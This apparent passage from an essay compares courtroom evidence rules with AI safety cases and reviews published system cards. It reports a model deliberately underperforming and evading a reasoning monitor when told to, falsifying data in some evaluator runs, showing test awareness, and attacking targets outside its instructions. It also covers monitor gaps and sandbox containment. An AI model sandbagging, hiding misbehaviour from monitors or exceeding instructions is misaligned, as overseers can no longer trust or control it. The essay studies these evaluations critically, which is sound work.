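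Another of Sutton's arguments is less convincing. He finds it puzzling to trust STRmix when it calculates that a person contributed 7% of the DNA in a sample, but doubt its results for samples with a share that small. A program could easily be accurate enough to show that a contribution is small without being accurate about whose it is, just as a blurred photograph can show that somebody is far away without showing their face.

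The size of the likelihood ratio also deserves caution. If STRmix's assumptions are correct, at most about 1 in 49 million non-contributors should get a ratio that high. Even if none of the 300,000 people in the study did, that would only put the upper limit at about 1 in 100,000, so the 1 in 49 million figure still depends on the model. Sutton quotes a line from the trial record calling such software "a major improvement over purely subjective interpretation". The line comes from PCAST, which warned in its next sentence that the programs still needed careful scrutiny, including to determine when they become unreliable.

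The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The New York laboratory had done no internal validation of STRmix, while the Michigan laboratory had done some but presented it incompletely. Both courts considered whether the software worked in the laboratory that used it, and Sutton's opinion would have been much harder to justify without the Michigan laboratory's own tests. The Third Circuit has since admitted results from TrueAllele and agreed with "substantially all" of Sutton's points.

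Sutton applied the older version of Rule 702. Under the 2023 text, a judge would have to be more careful about leaving doubts over part (d) to the jury. The result would probably be the same, though, because the court found that the laboratory had reliably applied the method. Even after a judge makes that finding, the other side can still attack the evidence at trial.

### Proposed Rule 707

An expert who relies on a computer program has to satisfy Rule 702. The position is less clear when a party offers the program's output without an expert, for example through an employee who ran a face-recognition search but doesn't know how the system works. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), the committee recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for such cases. Under the first version, "machine-generated" evidence would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if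 the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Simple instruments such as thermometers were exempt.

The committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposed rule, with the Justice Department casting the only vote against, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comments ran until February 2026. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics expected it to favour parties who could afford technical experts. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

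The committee revised the draft in May 2026. Furman gives the new text, which covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machine-generated evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

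Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the process "has been validated in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". They should also check whether the training data represent the population involved, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although validation studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it.

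The phrase "sufficiently similar" would leave much to the judge. For a DNA mixture, a court could compare the test with the case on the number of people, the smallest contributor's share, the total amount of DNA and the laboratory's equipment. The test might match on three of these and differ on the fourth, and the draft gives no way to decide which differences matter. A party could submit studies showing how the error rate changes with each factor, but the note doesn't require them.

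Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee chose not to publish the revised draft for comment and planned to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes how the experts invited to the committee's 15 October meeting in Boston struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were slowly moving toward shelving the wider project on AI evidence. Until a new rule takes effect, a party can offer an AI system's conclusion without an expert and argue that Rule 702 doesn't apply.

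## Published AI safety documents examined by the legal test

A reader can turn Rule 702 and PCAST's two kinds of validity into five questions for a safety case.

| Question | Legal counterpart | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Sufficient facts or data | The number of independent cases, and the limit they support |
| Does the test measure what it claims to? | Foundational validity | Evidence that scores follow the capability, behaviour or harm in the claim |
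| Did the testers run it competently? | Validity as applied | Logs, checks of the scoring, and corrections |
| Do the tested conditions match this deployment? | Fit, and internal validation | The tested checkpoint, configuration and tasks, next to those after release |
| Is the conclusion no stronger than the evidence? | Part (d) of Rule 702, on the expert's opinion | Error rates or margins, and a list of what the evidence doesn't cover |

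If the tested conditions have little to do with the deployment, good answers to the other questions can't make up for it, so the answers are not summed into a score.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but exclude internal and external deployment. A developer who followed all of them would have an argument for starting a training run, but would need another for releasing the model.

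The guidelines contain advice but no test results, so only some of the questions apply. The guidelines do well on competence. OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them, which serves the same purpose as PCAST's demand that examiners keep notes for others to check. It also recommends that developers track whether a model recognises tests and set levels at which that awareness blocks a run.

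To match conditions, OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from the training run itself, which is much better than using an older model. But training continues after each checkpoint, so a sandbox that contained one version may not contain a later one. Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI followed this advice in a particular run unless it publishes the safety case for that run.

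### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, contains far more evidence. It reports tests of several versions of the system.

| Test | What the testers ran | How the product differs |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (OpenAI's own tests of the model) | The model alone | The product adds classifiers and monitors |
| Honesty about its own work (OpenAI) | The model without OpenAI's standard instructions | OpenAI's own products include them |
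| Malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages (Gray Swan) | A checkpoint with safeguards on | Customers connect their own tools and data |
| Deception and sabotage (Apollo Research) | A near-final version | Later changes to the model |
| Coding tasks (OpenAI) | Astra in the real Codex scaffold, with simulated tools | Real tools, and customers outside OpenAI |

OpenAI usually states which version it tested, so a reader can judge each result separately. For one set of office tasks, it reports results with and without the policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. Users get this policy by default. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Testing only without the policy would have shown a gap of 15.4 percentage points between the two products, rather than 5.0.

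The best-supported conclusion in the card is that Astra has very dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI's experts asked it to break into a widely used browser and gave it no ideas of their own. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The first copy was a proxy for the public browser, and the experts removed the difference instead of arguing that it was harmless.

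One clean success is enough to show that a model can do something, but OpenAI's definition of "Critical" requires a model to be able to attack many well-protected critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI's conclusion may therefore go slightly beyond the evidence, but in the cautious direction, because OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before deployment.

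The conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology is weaker. OpenAI used four prediction tasks as proxies for the ability to design new biological threats, and Astra missed the cutoff on all of them. It came closest on predicting how well modified virus shells package DNA, where it scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. For the other three, OpenAI says that setting a cutoff was difficult and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also describes its capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a score of 0.528 doesn't show that the true figure is below 0.600.

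Astra could also have deliberately underperformed on the tests, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Nothing in the card suggests that Astra sandbagged in the biology tests without being told to. But OpenAI does not mention its doubt about catching sandbagging when it states its conclusions on biology and on whether Astra could speed up AI research.

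OpenAI handled ordinary refusals better. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% cutoff for the "High" level, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%, and it treats Astra as High in biology. A developer who reported only the 63% would have wrongly treated the refusals as evidence that the model could not answer.

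The card also records mistakes. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. It is retiring a biology test partly because some interim checkpoints had inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that only one answer was right. Neither mistake seems to have changed a threshold decision, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both.

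### Better than the last model

Most of the card's claims about Astra's behaviour compare it with Sol. In the simulation of internal Codex tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. OpenAI cautions that internal tasks don't directly measure how safe the model is when customers use it. In July, OpenAI wrote that a test should reflect the mix and length of real jobs, but this simulation regenerated only the last turn of each conversation, so it could miss problems that build up over several turns.

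Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original ones. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks where a model was aware of the test and didn't write that down.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test its version of Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra also mentioned being tested in up to 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. This conclusion answers the fifth question very well.

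OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a much shorter summary published the same day, repeats the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol and cites the coding result, but leaves out the limits that test awareness places on this evidence. The current summary in the full card mentions those limits. Someone who reads only the overview will draw a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

### The decision to release Astra

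The release depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not define that phrase numerically. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak the system with its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This evidence is relevant and comes from the right configuration, but the card omits how many hours these organisations spent and how many attempts they made, so outsiders could not use the result in a calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues.

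The level of protection also depends on how a customer reaches the model. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned actions doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, an interface that doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. A safety case that referred to "Astra with monitoring" without specifying the interface would describe several different systems.

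The card's section on safeguards is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI withholds the rest of the report partly because it could help attackers. That is a fair reason, but it means outside readers cannot check the most important step, from the test results to the judgement that the remaining risk is low enough.

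### Anthropic's comparison with an earlier model

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) relies on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, at a more important point in the argument. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties.

This argument combines an upper-bound warrant for capability with an equivalence warrant for alignment. It is reasonable, and takes much less work than starting again for every model. But like xAI's comparison of Grok Code Fast 1 with Grok 4, it is only as good as the evidence about the older model. An outside reader also needs to know what level of risk counts as "very low", because the threshold is stated only in those words.

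A model that is less capable overall can still be more capable in a dangerous area. Suppose an older model scores 80 on coding, 80 on biology and 40 on cyberattacks, while a new one scores 70, 60 and 60. The new model's average is lower, 63 against 67, but it is much better at cyberattacks. The comparison therefore has to hold for each dangerous capability separately.

A comparison between models also has to use comparable configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers a single model released under two names. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Using separate names is good practice because it makes people less likely to quote a result for the wrong configuration. A capability test on Mythos can serve as an upper bound for Fable, as long as the extra safeguards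 only remove abilities. A test of how often Fable refuses dangerous requests is weak evidence about Mythos. If testers compared a new model without safeguards to an older one with them, the new model could look more capable merely because nothing was blocking its answers.

### When the check on a test is faulty

A developer may support a benchmark with an audit of whether it measures the right thing. In one common kind, the auditor edits the test questions. Harmless edits, such as a new layout, should not change the score, while edits that alter the meaning should often change it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and recorded the mistakes in their own work.

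They found five kinds of mistake, none of which a reader could have seen in the final numbers:

- Some edits never reached the model. The audit changed the style of the answer labels, but the scoring program built its own version of each question and ignored the change.
- The software that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's replies to TruthfulQA, and counted the rest as wrong.
- A scoring program looked only at the model's most likely next words. When the possible answers weren't among them, every edit appeared to have no effect.
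- The statistics treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated, which made the results look less certain than they were.
- The audit's main measure rewarded benchmarks on which changing the meaning changes the answer. The social-bias benchmark BBQ works the other way round, because a fair model should give the same answer whichever group the question mentions.

The first mistake can reverse a result. The main measure divides the effect of the meaningful edits by the effect of the harmless ones, or by 0.01 if the harmless effect is smaller. Suppose meaningful edits move the score by 0.05 and harmless ones by 0.10. The ratio is 0.5, which counts against the benchmark. If the harmless edits never reach the model, their measured effect is zero and the ratio becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5, which looks excellent.

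When Li and colleagues checked the program that displayed the questions, only 0.2% of the label edits on TruthfulQA seemed to have had no effect, but in the program that scored them the figure was 100%. They introduced one of the five mistakes while fixing another, and caught it only by looking at the raw probabilities behind the scores.

The study proposes six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark it examined could pass all six, because the researchers had not yet put two of the checks into practice. The study shows that a careful team can make several such mistakes in one project, but it can't show how common they are, because it covers only 200 questions per benchmark and a single codebase. To answer the question about competence, a reviewer needs the logs and the code as well as the published score.

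### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Few people seem to have directly compared evidence law with AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues come fairly close, but they draw more on safety engineering and its regulation than on the rules of evidence. Legal work such as the draft Rule 707 mostly concerns the reverse question of when a court should accept an AI system's output. The comparison therefore needs its own testing.

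Courts mostly decide what has already happened, such as whose DNA was on a gun, while a safety case predicts harm that may never have happened before. Claims about past incidents can have the same difficulty. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but this is still a claim about something that didn't happen.

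The standard of proof differs even more. "More likely than not" makes sense in a dispute over money, where a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, but it would be reckless where a mistake could cause a disaster. In the earlier example with a limit of one in ten million per year, even a developer who was 80% sure of its argument was accepting a risk 2,000 times the limit.

Rule 702 also sets only a minimum standard, and a jury can still reject evidence that a judge has admitted. Similarly, a safety document with acceptable answers to all five questions deserves a careful reading, but the developer may still have to conclude that the system is too dangerous to release.

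A court applies the same rule to both sides' experts, but a safety reviewer should hold evidence that a system is safe to a stricter standard than evidence that it is dangerous. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its instructions, but it may have noticed that the targets were fake. A court might exclude the result because of that doubt. A reviewer should still take it seriously, because ignoring a true warning could do far more harm than investigating a false one.

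Reviewers can also be specialists, so they have less need than a jury for a rule that excludes weak evidence. They can weigh several imperfect studies together, as Justice Stevens wanted in *Joiner*, provided the studies don't all share the same flaw.

In *Gissantaner*, Judge Sutton could leave the missing error rates to cross-examination because a trial has an opposing side. Nobody cross-examines a developer about its system card, so a missing error rate should count more heavily against a safety case than it would against an expert in court.

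Courts had admitted firearms comparisons for decades when PCAST could find only one suitable study of their accuracy. They had also admitted bite-mark comparisons, which PCAST judged to be far from scientifically valid. Judges could cite other judges who had accepted these methods, and the missing measurements were never made. The same could happen with AI safety cases if developers copy the format of the last one and reviewers accept it because it looks familiar.

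The main lesson from the legal test is to ask for each kind of proof separately. In *Hillary*, the laboratory's lack of validation was enough for the court to exclude the STRmix results. A safety reviewer can apply the same rule when a developer has tested a different configuration from the one it sells.

### Why companies may not write strong safety cases

An honest safety case may show that a company should not release a product it has spent heavily to build. A case strong enough to support a limit like one in ten million would take a long time to write, if anyone could write it, and a competitor might release its own model in the meantime. On this argument, companies will seldom produce such cases voluntarily and will tend to produce weaker ones that justify what they already planned to do.

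OpenAI's statements support parts of this. It says that the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard for AI safety cases to be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. On 1 December, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported OpenAI's view that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

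Companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, though Anthropic says that safety incidents had nothing to do with its decision. These examples are weak evidence that a company will write a rigorous safety case, because it can pause without one.

A second reply, which seems right, is that a modest safety case is still worth having. The Astra card reports that the monitor has gaps and that OpenAI might miss sandbagging, though it doesn't establish a numerical level of risk. If a company had to claim near-certainty before publishing anything, it would have a reason to leave such admissions out.

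Companies can also change their staff's incentives. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for several senior leaders to review each safety case, and for each leader to have a veto over the run. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Several vetoes are better than one only if the reviewers look for themselves. If three leaders each have a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw independently, the chance that at least one will is 94%. If all three read the same summary and it leaves out the flaw, the chance is close to zero. The reviewers also share an incentive to approve the run, because they all work for a company that wants it to go ahead.

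The most promising reply is that common rules would remove the disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI makes this argument in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, saying that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed minimum levels of rigour. But a standard helps only if careless competitors have to follow it too.

### Who should judge the case

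OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman do not say how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

The proposed limits depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity figures, but outsiders can't verify them because the company calculates them with internal code. Perplexity would therefore be a poor basis for a limit on its own, though OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests. For the first limit, the company wants the evidence to focus on whether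 people can monitor the model. That could be demanding, because Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about each stage of a model's development, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is further from the product team than the executives are, but it is still part of the same organisation.

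Outside testers are more independent, but they rarely see the whole argument. Apollo had three days with Astra, and UK AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors would work when the model acts as an agent. Reviewers spent three months going through every step of DeepMind's inability case and found problems that more testing would probably have missed.

A review of that kind could borrow several practices from the courts. Judge Neff appointed her own experts in *Gissantaner*, and a regulator, rather than the developer, could likewise choose the reviewers. Courts also let opposing experts examine trade secrets if they keep them confidential. Reviewers could read OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report on the same terms. One reviewer could have the job of arguing against release, because a safety case normally has no opponent.

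Independent experts sometimes disagree, as Neff's two did. A three-month review is also long enough for a developer to have a newer model ready. A regulator could reserve full reviews for models that, like Astra, cross a serious threshold, and accept a shorter check for changes that the developer had described and tested in advance. In either case, the reviewers should publish their reasons and state which of the developer's answers they confirmed from the original data and which they took on trust.
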